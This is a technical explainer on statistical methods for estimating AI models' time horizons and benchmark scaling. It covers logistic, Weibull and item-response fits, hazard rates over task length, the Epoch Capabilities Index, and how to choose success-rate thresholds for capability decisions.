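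METR also fitted Weibull and Cauchy curves, and tried minimizing squared errors instead of maximizing the likelihood. Using squared errors reduces the influence of failures on very easy tasks. When a run fails, the log-likelihood penalty for predicting a 99.9% chance of success is ten times the penalty for predicting 50%, while the squared error is only four times as large.

Other methods use no fixed formula for the curve. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting set of success rates that never rises with task length. Local regression fits a separate straight line around each length, using the nearest half of the data and giving closer tasks more weight. The resulting curve can follow bumps in the data, but it may also rise with task length.

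Among the reasonable methods, the longest 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the longest 80% horizon was about twice the shortest. Most alternatives shortened the 50% horizon, and many lengthened the 80% horizon. For four of the curves, METR also published horizons corrected for errors in human time, along with the percentage changes. The approximate uncorrected values follow from those:

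| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 7.6 hours |
| Reliability ceiling | 11 hours | 77 minutes | 7.1 hours |
| Weibull | 11 hours | 68 minutes | 6.8 hours |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 7.9 hours |

The correction is very uncertain, but it brings the four 50% horizons much closer together. Much of the disagreement between the curves may therefore come from how errors in human time affect each one.

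### Testing the curves on unseen tasks

A flexible curve can fit known results closely and still predict new ones badly, so METR used leave-one-family-out testing. For each model and task family, it fitted the curve to the model's results on all the other families, then predicted the results it had left out. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because similar tasks from the same family would have stayed in the data used to fit the curve.

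The shared-slope logistic curve predicted best, whether METR scored by likelihood or by squared error. METR's explanation is that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more error through noise than it removes. One model's results on a few dozen families give only a rough estimate of its slope, which a few odd failures can change a lot. A shared slope draws on the results of all the models. The true slopes may still differ, but by too little to measure well with this suite.

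Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions did almost as well. The test can't show which curve is right beyond 30 hours, because METR has no tasks that long to leave out.

### Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes

All the logistic versions assume that latent difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) tested this assumption with 26 AI models and the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They compared two new fits with a baseline, the shared-slope logistic curve.

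Their shared-spline fit replaces the straight line with a flexible curve:

log odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can bend but never decreases. All 26 models share the same f and β. METR had also tried splines, with a separate one for each model, but these did no better than the shared-slope curve.

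Their other fit is an item-response model, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. It gives each task its own latent difficulty:

difficulty of a task = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect makes a family of tasks harder or easier than its human times suggest, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The fit also accounts for the fact that repeated runs tend to agree. To get a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average the predicted success rate over the spread of difficulties at each human time, so the curve describes a task drawn at random.

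They split the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, each with three sets of weights (by task, by family and METR's square-root compromise), which makes 12 measures. Two of the scores, likelihood and squared error, test the whole curve.

The other two scores test the horizons directly. At the 50% level, the penalty is 0.5 points for each failure on a task shorter than the model's horizon and for each success on a longer one. At the 80% level, the penalty is 0.8 points for each failure on a shorter task and 0.2 points for each success on a longer one.

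Both new fits scored better than the baseline on all 12 measures, and the baseline beat METR's standard curve on 11 of them. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual models the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models the three curves nearly coincide.

The new fits do better because f is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task is barely more difficult for these models than a 3-minute one, so a single straight line misses the success rates on either side of the flat stretch.

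Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the plateau. The plateau may arise partly because the task-length labels include the time people spent reading instructions. If a 15-minute task differs from a 5-minute one mainly in how long its instructions take to read, we shouldn't expect it to be much harder for an AI model.

Once rescaled, the ability estimates (α) from the item-response fit match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the fit's own horizons do. A model's ability estimate depends on its results across the whole suite, so a plateau over a small part of the range hardly affects it. METR's numbers may therefore measure ability well even where they are inaccurate as horizons.

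### A half-life for AI models

None of these fits explains why models fail more often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the model's half-life. A model with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

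Success would fall exponentially with task length if a task were a chain of steps and the model had to get every one right. The 80% horizon should then be 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures of 15 and 59 minutes give 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Exponential curves drawn over METR's results fitted about as well as the logistic ones, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord did not test this formally and called the evidence suggestive.

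In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) found a similar pattern on 50 problems from a website of mathematical programming puzzles. They sorted the problems into six buckets and fitted an exponential curve to the success rates of each of 22 model set-ups. The curve explained a median of 92% of the variation between buckets. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the exponential fit gave a half-life of 4.1 hours, close to the 4.3-hour horizon from the logistic fit, although the half-life ranged from 3.8 to 5 hours depending on the number of buckets.

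The good fit is only weak evidence that success depends on a chain of steps. As Holmes and Schmitt point out, these puzzles often depend on one mathematical insight, and little can go wrong once the solver has it.

A different mechanism produces an exact logistic curve. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post, suggests that longer tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain one very hard step. In its toy version, a 30-minute task gets 30 random numbers and a model with a one-hour horizon gets 60. The model succeeds if it has the highest of the 90 numbers, which has a probability of 60/90, or 67%. In general, the chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*), the formula for model A in the earlier examples.

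This predicts a slope of 1 with natural logarithms. The fitted slopes of the AI models in METR's 2025 data range from 0.71 to 1.13 and are mostly a little below 1, which is consistent with the post's prediction if errors in human time flatten the curves. But the toy version leaves out failures on easier steps, and the constant-hazard version leaves out the models' ability to recover from mistakes. Ord replied that the constant hazard rate was a first approximation and would probably be beaten eventually.

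### The case for declining hazard rates

By February 2026, Ord had given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change of mind to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted Weibull curves to METR's data:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, the success curve is an exponential decay. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans. If a human and an AI model had the same 50% horizon, the human would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

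The logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord finds the Weibull somewhat more plausible. The choice makes a large difference at high reliability, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

### Why one curve can't settle the cause

A success curve compares tasks of different lengths rather than following one task from start to finish, so it can suggest a falling hazard rate even if the rate is constant within each task.

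Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes for some model, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 4 hours. The model's overall success rate falls to 50% for tasks of 45 minutes, 25% for tasks of 4 hours and 12.5% for tasks of 8 hours. The hazard rate is constant within each kind of task, but it seems to decline overall because the first halving takes 45 minutes and the third takes 4 hours. This happens because the model almost never completes the hard tasks at longer lengths, so nearly all its remaining successes are on the easy ones.

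Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved how much it limits what a fitted curve can show. In Zhao's model, some tasks are riskier than others throughout, but the hazard rate rises or falls with progress in the same way in all of them. A Weibull curve with a fitted *k* of 0.6 then shows only that the *k* within tasks is at least 0.6. The hazard rate within tasks could be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind would not narrow this down.

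The same holds for logistic curves, where *k* within tasks must be at least β (defined with natural logarithms). METR's average β of about 0.87 allows a falling, constant or rising rate, while a β above 1 would allow only a rising one. β is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, so comparing the two horizons is a quick check.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If a model passes half of its runs on one-hour tasks and every task is equally hard, two runs on the same task will both pass 25% of the time. If it instead always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest, both runs will pass 50% of the time.

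Zhao turned this into a test of how the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as passing a comparable two-hour task once. If the rate falls with progress, the early minutes are the riskiest, and two runs include them twice. Passing twice is then as hard as passing a single task more than twice as long. If the rate rises, the equivalent single task is less than twice as long.

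The differences are small. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would pass a one-hour task twice in a row about 36% of the time if the rate is constant. A falling rate could lower this only to 33%, while a rising rate with a *k* of 2 would raise it to 43%.

Zhao applied the test to METR's data from both versions of the suite. For Claude Opus 4.6, passing a task twice was as hard as passing once on a task 1.4 times as long, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 1.9. For GPT-5 in the older data, the factor was 1.2, with an interval of 1.1 to 1.4. No model had an interval entirely above 2, so the test gave no evidence of a falling rate.

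For the leading models, defined as those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, most intervals were entirely below 2, which points to a rising rate. But the result depends on which data Zhao used:

| Data used | Older suite: leading models with interval below 2 | Version 1.1: leading models with interval below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
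| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Runs that start together might fail together because of a server fault, which would make tasks look more different than they are and make the hazard rate seem to rise. To guard against this, Zhao also compared only runs from batches that started at least an hour apart.

The last row is harder to dismiss. In version 1.1, the evidence for a rising rate disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Zhao suggests that differences between the two sets of tasks or errors in the human completion times may explain this, but could not confirm either.

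The test also assumes that the spread of task difficulty is the same at every length, that the success curve is logistic, and that METR's choice of which tasks to run more often isn't related to the results in a way that would distort the test. Zhao could not verify these assumptions from the data. The first two are open to doubt because Nguyen and Fithian let the spread vary with human time and found that a curve with a plateau predicts better than a logistic one.

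Even if all of them hold, a rising rate across tasks describes what happens within a task only if a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. Otherwise, the rising rate could mean that latent difficulty grows faster than human time. METR's data can't separate these explanations, because each task has only one length.

### Following errors through a single task

Researchers can measure the hazard rate directly by building tasks with steps they can score one by one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested without written reasoning had less than a 50% chance of completing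 15 turns with no mistakes.

The error rate per turn rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy also dropped somewhat when the history had no mistakes, so the length of the text mattered too. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering, so it is doubtful that this effect explains the leading models' failures.

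The hazard rate can also differ between parts of the same task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, process 400 records one at a time, counting them, copying and adding up some of their contents, and flagging repeats. Its hazard rate for recognizing repeats rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because only later records could repeat ones from much earlier. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

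These tasks are much simpler than METR's, and their length is measured in steps instead of human time. To find out whether hazard rates rise or fall in real software work, Zhao proposes running models repeatedly on each of several nested versions of the same task, such as the first hour, the first two hours and the whole of a four-hour job.

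## How the task mix shapes a benchmark's rise over time

A single model's success curve falls as tasks get harder. When evaluators run successive models on the same benchmark, the overall scores form a second curve, which rises as models improve and is often S-shaped too. The task mix helps determine its shape, so scores over time can show a slowdown or a surge even when progress was steady.

### The test characteristic curve

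As models improve, each bucket keeps its weight in the overall score, while its success rate rises with the model's 50% horizon *h*:

score at horizon *h* = sum over all buckets of (share of tasks × success rate at *h*)

In psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests, this is called the test characteristic curve. It usually shows the expected number of correct answers at each level of ability. In an example from the textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, someone of a certain ability has a 73%, 57%, 69% and 62% chance of correctly answering the four questions on a test, so their expected score is the sum, about 2.6 out of 4. Repeating the sum at every level of ability gives the curve.

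The curve describes the test and doesn't depend on who takes it. Harder questions shift the curve to the right, so a person of the same ability gets a lower score (Hambleton and Jones, 1993, *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*).

A task adds most to the rise when its length is close to the horizon. In the running example, a model passes a task of *t* minutes with probability *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). When the horizon grows by a small percentage, *p* rises in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time, but only 0.055 for one it passes 6% or 94% of the time. The overall score therefore rises fastest while the horizon is moving through the lengths where tasks are most concentrated.

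### Steady progress on three suites

Suppose the best model's horizon doubles every six months and the slope of the success curve stays constant. Model A is the best model in year 3 and model B is the best in year 4, so B's horizon is four times A's.

| Year | 50% horizon | Easy-heavy suite | Even suite | Hard-heavy suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 35% | 16% | 4% |
| 2 | 4 minutes | 60% | 31% | 10% |
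| 3 | 16 minutes | 79% | 50% | 21% |
| 4 | 64 minutes | 90% | 69% | 40% |
| 5 | 256 minutes | 96% | 84% | 65% |

On the easy-heavy suite, progress seems to be slowing, with the first yearly gain more than four times the last. On the hard-heavy suite the yearly gains grow, and someone who saw only that chart might report that AI progress was accelerating. The even suite gives an almost straight line. The easy-heavy score rises fastest at a horizon of about a minute and a half, and the hard-heavy score at almost three hours.

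Converting the scores to odds removes most of the illusion. The odds then grow by a factor of between 2.2 and 2.9 each year on all three suites. A gain from 90% to 96% multiplies the odds by about as much as a gain from 10% to 21%, even though it looks smaller.

Odds help less when a suite has no tasks of medium length. With 50 one-minute tasks and 50 tasks of 256 minutes, the scores would be 25%, 41%, 50%, 59% and 75%. Progress seems to slow and then recover, because in the middle years the models have mostly mastered the short tasks and still fail nearly all the long ones. The odds double in the first and last steps but grow by only 45% in each of the two between. The textbook also mentions such plateaus. In its exercises, ten questions with evenly spaced difficulties give a nearly straight curve, while ten of similar difficulty give a clear S.

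A gap in task difficulty matters even more when a model improves only on tasks of certain difficulties. If model A became much better only at tasks of 20 to 60 minutes, none of the suites here would show it. Sun and colleagues proved a general version of this. An improvement can be undetectable, however many times the model repeats each question, if it covers a range of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap. Enough repetitions will reveal an improvement over any wider range.

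In eight of the 25 benchmarks studied, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the difficulty range. It covered over a fifth for AMC23, which has only 40 mathematics questions, but it was still 16.5% for HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems. The result describes the worst case, since real improvements usually spread over many difficulties, as in the example with the hole, where the score kept rising.

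Adding a few questions can narrow the gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulties. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to match the missing difficulties, then had people check the results. Three new questions per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Every benchmark eventually becomes too easy to track progress. Epoch AI points out that it is also too hard at the start, when a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Schools have a smaller version of this problem when they measure what pupils have learned. Hambleton and Jones advise giving easier questions before the course and harder ones after it, then comparing estimated abilities instead of scores.

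Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to 38 benchmarks and 179 models. They gave every model a capability *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If capability is the natural logarithm of the horizon, a suite of only 16-minute tasks has a slope of 1 in the running example, while the even suite, with tasks from 1 to 256 minutes, has a slope of about 0.55. The easy-heavy and hard-heavy suites also follow the formula quite well, with difficulties of about 2 minutes and a little under 2 hours, respectively. Once those difficulties are estimated, the three charts in the table show the same steady progress.

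Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to put all the benchmarks on one scale. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the fit gives the second a higher difficulty, and a model that has taken only the second can then be compared with one that has taken only the first. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores and kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The formula depends on differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. They fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

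On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The rate appeared to double in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A single benchmark would be poor evidence of a speed-up, since one with mostly hard tasks shows a speed-up even when there is none. But the joined scale can also mislead, because in simulations with no acceleration, the detection method still found one 38% of the time on average.

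Epoch AI now maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current version also uses Bayesian modelling to give each estimate a measure of uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

Ho and colleagues note several weaknesses. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because most models still score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat and gives little information about where it will rise. The method also treats each benchmark's score as one data point, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. This is the problem of unequal groups again, with benchmarks in place of buckets. The S-shape is also just a convenient choice, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well.

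The most basic simplification is to treat each model as having only one capability. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on the coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the index with several capabilities per model and found four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering benchmarks. If a model improved on only one of these, the change in its score on the single scale would depend on how many benchmarks of that kind the index contains.

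### A benchmark as a sensor

One forum post compares a benchmark to a sensor that works only within a certain range. A small difference in capability clearly changes the score in the middle of the curve, but even a large difference barely changes it near either end.

The manual for Stata's *irtgraph tcc*, a command that plots test characteristic curves, has an example with nine questions. Expected scores of 4, 6 and 7.5 correspond to abilities of −0.59, 0.78 and 2.31. Each extra point therefore represents about 0.7 units of ability between scores of 4 and 6, and about one unit between 6 and 7.5.

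The forum post turns this into an error bar for Epoch's index:

uncertainty in capability = typical scatter of the scores ÷ steepness of the curve at that score

A model that scored 50% on the private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics benchmark, would have an estimated index value of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75. If it scored 95%, the estimate would be 176, plus or minus 4. The error bar is about five times as wide at 95% because the logistic curve is about a fifth as steep there as at 50%.

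According to the post, readers should not rely on its exact numbers. It assumes that scores scatter by the same amount everywhere on the curve, but they scatter less near the ends. If the scatter shrank as it does for independent tasks of equal difficulty, the error bar at a score of 95% would be about 1.7 instead of 4. The benchmark would still be less precise there, but by less than in the post's example.

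Test designers calculate a test's precision from its tasks, using the test information function. When all tasks have the same slope β, with natural logarithms, the information is β² times the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the information. The table applies this to two suites of 100 tasks, with β known to be 1 and one independent run per task. Each entry is the approximate factor by which the 95% interval extends above and below the horizon.

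| Model's true horizon | 100 tasks of 16 minutes | 20 tasks in each of the five buckets |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 256 minutes | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 17 hours | 4.9 | 2.5 |

A benchmark whose tasks are all the same length gives the most precise estimates for models whose ability is near that length and very poor estimates for models far above it. Briggs, in *Test Characteristic Curves, Information Functions, and SEM*, shows the same trade-off with two three-question tests. An evaluator comparing two current models might reasonably choose tasks of one length, but an evaluator tracking progress over several years needs a range of task lengths.

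Spreading tasks across difficulty levels doesn't help if the tasks hardly separate strong models from weak ones. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) plotted the information function for several language-model benchmarks against the abilities of the models tested. One benchmark's curve was low and flat, so its questions did not measure ability precisely at any level.

### Does a horizon add anything to accuracy?

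The critic who counted 14 METR tasks between one and four hours long also argued that time horizons may add little to plain accuracy. The critic estimated horizons using only each model's overall accuracy, the spread of task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7, and still got METR's exponential trend. Under this method, two models with the same overall accuracy get the same horizon, even if one passed the short tasks and failed the long ones while the other did the reverse.

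A commenter replied that this is what one should expect if task lengths are spread evenly in log time. Imagine that a model passes every task up to its horizon and fails every longer one. Its accuracy then shows how far along the scale the horizon lies. Real success curves fall gradually, but a logistic curve is symmetric, so the failures below the horizon roughly cancel out the successes above it. For a suite that runs evenly from one second to 30 hours:

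horizon = 1 second × 108,000^accuracy

The tasks in METR's 2025 suite are spread evenly enough across difficulty that a model's average success rate gives a good estimate of its horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average of 72% gives a horizon of 71 minutes, compared with METR's 59. o3 has no published score on the SWAA tasks, but if it passed all of them, its average would be 78%, which gives 134 minutes, compared with METR's 110. Both estimates are about 20% too high, a small error compared with METR's confidence intervals.

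The formula also explains why accuracy and horizons show the same trend. Each doubling of the horizon adds about six percentage points to accuracy, so when accuracy rises linearly, the horizon, measured in human time, grows exponentially. On METR's suite, the critic was largely right that the two measures give the same information about the trend.

When task lengths are unevenly spread, a model's horizon can differ from the length of the task at the same percentile as its score. Model A has a true horizon of 16 minutes. It scores 79% on the easy-heavy suite, where the task 79% of the way up the list takes 4 minutes, and 21% on the hard-heavy suite, where the corresponding task takes 64 minutes. Assuming that the easy-heavy suite is evenly spread also distorts the trend. The horizon would appear to have grown sixfold in the first year and only 1.5-fold in the last, when it had quadrupled every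 year.

The critic's own method is better than this because it uses the actual task lengths. It is essentially the shortcut METR uses for benchmarks that publish only an overall score, so it also depends on choosing the right slope. Model C's curve is twice as steep as A's. With the slope fixed at A's value, C would get a horizon of 28 minutes on the easy-heavy suite and 9 minutes on the hard-heavy one, instead of 16.

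On the even suite, the method gives the right 50% horizon for both models but doesn't show that C's 80% horizon is twice as long as A's. Overall accuracy also can't show whether success falls with task length, and without that pattern a horizon has no clear meaning.

Across different benchmarks, accuracy is a less dependable substitute for METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues tested how well other scores predict the logarithm of those horizons. Their joined scale accounted for 85% of the variation among models held out from the fit. The median of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a METR horizon.

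## Reading a capability threshold off the curve

A capability threshold ties a decision to a level of performance. For example, a developer might add a safeguard once models can do tasks of a certain length. A success curve gives a horizon for every success rate, and few decisions depend on a model succeeding exactly half the time, although most people check the threshold against the 50% horizon.

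### Horizons at other success rates

In METR's model, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. Setting them equal to p/(1 − p) and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

METR calculates its 80% horizons this way. At 80%, the fraction (1 − p)/p is one quarter, so a model with β = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. At β = 0.6, close to the value for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth as long. The table gives the horizons for a model that, like Opus 4.6, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

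| Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 90% | 80 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 80% | 3 hours | 71 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 20% | 48 hours | 121 hours |
| 10% | 108 hours | 467 hours |

At β = 0.6, the 10% horizon is 39 times the 50% horizon, or 467 hours, which is nearly three months of full-time work. The longest task in version 1.1 of METR's suite takes 30 hours, so the 467-hour figure is extrapolated from the formula and no result on the suite could contradict it.

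Extending METR's alternative fits for Opus 4.6 (shared-slope and Weibull) in the same way puts the 10% horizon at roughly 120 hours, a quarter of the standard curve's figure, although the 50% horizons from all three curves lie between 8 and 12 hours. The 99% horizons also differ widely, at about 8 seconds with the Weibull curve, 20 seconds with the standard one and 2 minutes with the shared slope.

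The horizons at different success rates also all come from the same fitted curve. METR points out that its curve has only two parameters, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. On the even suite, Model A from the earlier examples has a 50% horizon of 16 minutes and an 80% horizon of 4 minutes. If its success rate on the 256-minute tasks rose from 6% to 20% and nothing else changed, the best-fitting curve would become flatter. The 50% horizon would rise to 20 minutes, but the 80% horizon would fall to 3.4 minutes, so an evaluator watching only the 80% horizon would conclude that the model had got worse.

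### Crossing a threshold takes years

The same formula describes how success on tasks of one length rises as models improve. For the success rate to go from 10% to 90%, the odds must grow from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. If the slope stays the same, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/β), which is 6.3/β doublings.

At METR's average slope of 0.87, a model's horizon must double 7.3 times for its success rate on eight-hour tasks to rise from 10% to 90%. A model with a horizon of 38 minutes would already pass 10% of these tasks, but passing 90% would take a horizon of 100 hours. If horizons double every 4.3 months, as Moss estimates, this rise would take about two and a half years. Models that pass half of the eight-hour tasks would need another ten months to reach 80% and nearly three years to reach 99%. The claim that "AI can do eight-hour tasks" could therefore become true at almost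 any point in that period, depending on the success rate the speaker has in mind.

Success on a single task can rise faster than average success across tasks of the same length. In the earlier example where half the tasks of each length became harder for model C and the other half easier, C's success on any one task would climb from 10% to 90% in 3.2 doublings, while the average for tasks of that length would take 6. If a threshold concerns one specific dangerous task, the average is of little use for predicting when models will master it.

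### Dating a crossing

Even with an agreed success rate, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Thresholds of one working day (8 hours) and one working week (40 hours) both fall inside that interval, which spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at Moss's rate.

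Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in mid-January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Five weeks later, METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6, which it corrected to about 12 hours in early March. Cotra doesn't take that number literally but concluded that the forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

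Longer-range forecasts depend on how one extends the trend. METR originally forecast a one-month horizon, which it counts as 167 working hours, for 2030. Moss fitted four growth curves to the newer data, and all four described past results equally well. On average, steady exponential growth reached one month in September 2028, and a curve with accelerating growth reached it in November 2027. A curve that levels off almost never reached it.

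Progress since then has been faster than these averages. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. A month is a little over two doublings from a week, so if the figures refer to 50% horizons, models would reach the one-month mark around the middle of 2027 at that rate.

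### Choosing a success rate

The right success rate to require depends on how much harm a failure does and who notices it. Suppose a person can check a model's work on a one-hour task in ten minutes and, if it is wrong, does the task from scratch. Letting the model try first saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in six. If nobody checks the work and each failure later takes 50 hours to repair, the model has to succeed more than 98% of the time to save time on average.

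METR writes that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. The standard curve for Opus 4.6 reaches 98% at a task length of about one minute. A long chain of tasks requires an even higher success rate on each one, because a model that passes 99% of its tasks has only a 37% chance of completing 100 without a failure, if the failures are independent.

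A 50% horizon of eight hours doesn't mean people can give a model every task shorter than a working day. METR adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A better model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

Low success rates matter most for misuse. An attacker who can try repeatedly and easily tell when an attempt has worked may need only one success in ten. At METR's average slope and Moss's doubling time, models reach 10% success on tasks of a given length about 16 months before they reach 50%. A developer who waits for 50% success before adding a safeguard could therefore add it more than a year late.

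How much repeated attempts help depends on how the 10% success rate is spread across tasks. If every task has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. If the model always passes a tenth of the tasks and never passes the rest, retrying doesn't help. Real models fall in between. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying could raise its success rate there from about 50% to two thirds, or higher if it eventually passed some of the tasks it had always failed. An evaluation for misuse should therefore report how many tasks a model ever passes, as well as its average success rate. Its target mix should be the dangerous tasks in question, which METR's general suite of software work doesn't represent.

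### A typical task or a random one

An 80% horizon has two possible definitions when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. What Moss calls the "typical" horizon is the length at which a model passes a task of average difficulty for its length 80% of the time. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it passes 80% of tasks drawn at random. Model C has a typical 80% horizon of 8 minutes and a marginal one of just over 3 minutes. The two definitions agree at 50% if the hard and easy tasks balance out, because the lower success rate on hard tasks then offsets the higher rate on easy ones.

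For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimate of 15 minutes falls between Moss's two estimates of 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes. For a later model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's estimates were about 110 and 5 minutes, and METR's was 42 minutes.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, said METR's method was closer to the marginal definition and expected a more complete analysis to lengthen its 80% horizons. Errors in human task times flatten the fitted curve, which shortens the 80% horizon. Removing them should raise METR's figure to the true marginal horizon, and the typical horizon should be even longer. Moss's marginal estimates are instead shorter than METR's, the opposite of what Kwa expected.

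The statistician Alexander Barry agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to report, but blamed errors in estimated human times for Moss's short marginal horizons. Barry recalled hearing that, for tasks where METR had both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Barry's own horizons are longer, but apply only to tasks with measured times.

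Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figures were typical but still doubted that they match the marginal definition exactly, since METR never averages over the spread in difficulty. The size of that spread is still disputed. Moss treated human times as exact and acknowledged that modelling their errors could change the result. Barry's explanation is plausible, but his competing figures come from a comment that gives few details of the method.

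The choice of definition can move a threshold date considerably. With steady exponential growth, Moss's model reaches an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones. With accelerating growth, the two dates are 11 months apart.

Below 50%, the effect reverses. Model C's typical 10% horizon is 48 minutes, but its marginal one is just over two hours, because some two-hour tasks are easy for their length. Someone worried about misuse would underestimate C by looking only at typical tasks, and an attacker who can pick the easy tasks would succeed more often than even the marginal horizon suggests.

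### Equal multiples, unequal gains

Time-horizon charts usually have a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian find that the first rise is much easier to achieve, because difficulty for AI models hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes.

Suppose a model's success rate falls only from 52% on 3-minute tasks to 48% on 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is about 9 minutes. A model that does two percentage points better at every length has a horizon of 30 minutes, and one that does two points worse has a horizon of 3 minutes, so a four-point difference in success rate produces a tenfold difference in horizon. With METR's average slope, by contrast, a tenfold longer horizon would raise the success rate on a given task from 50% to 88%.

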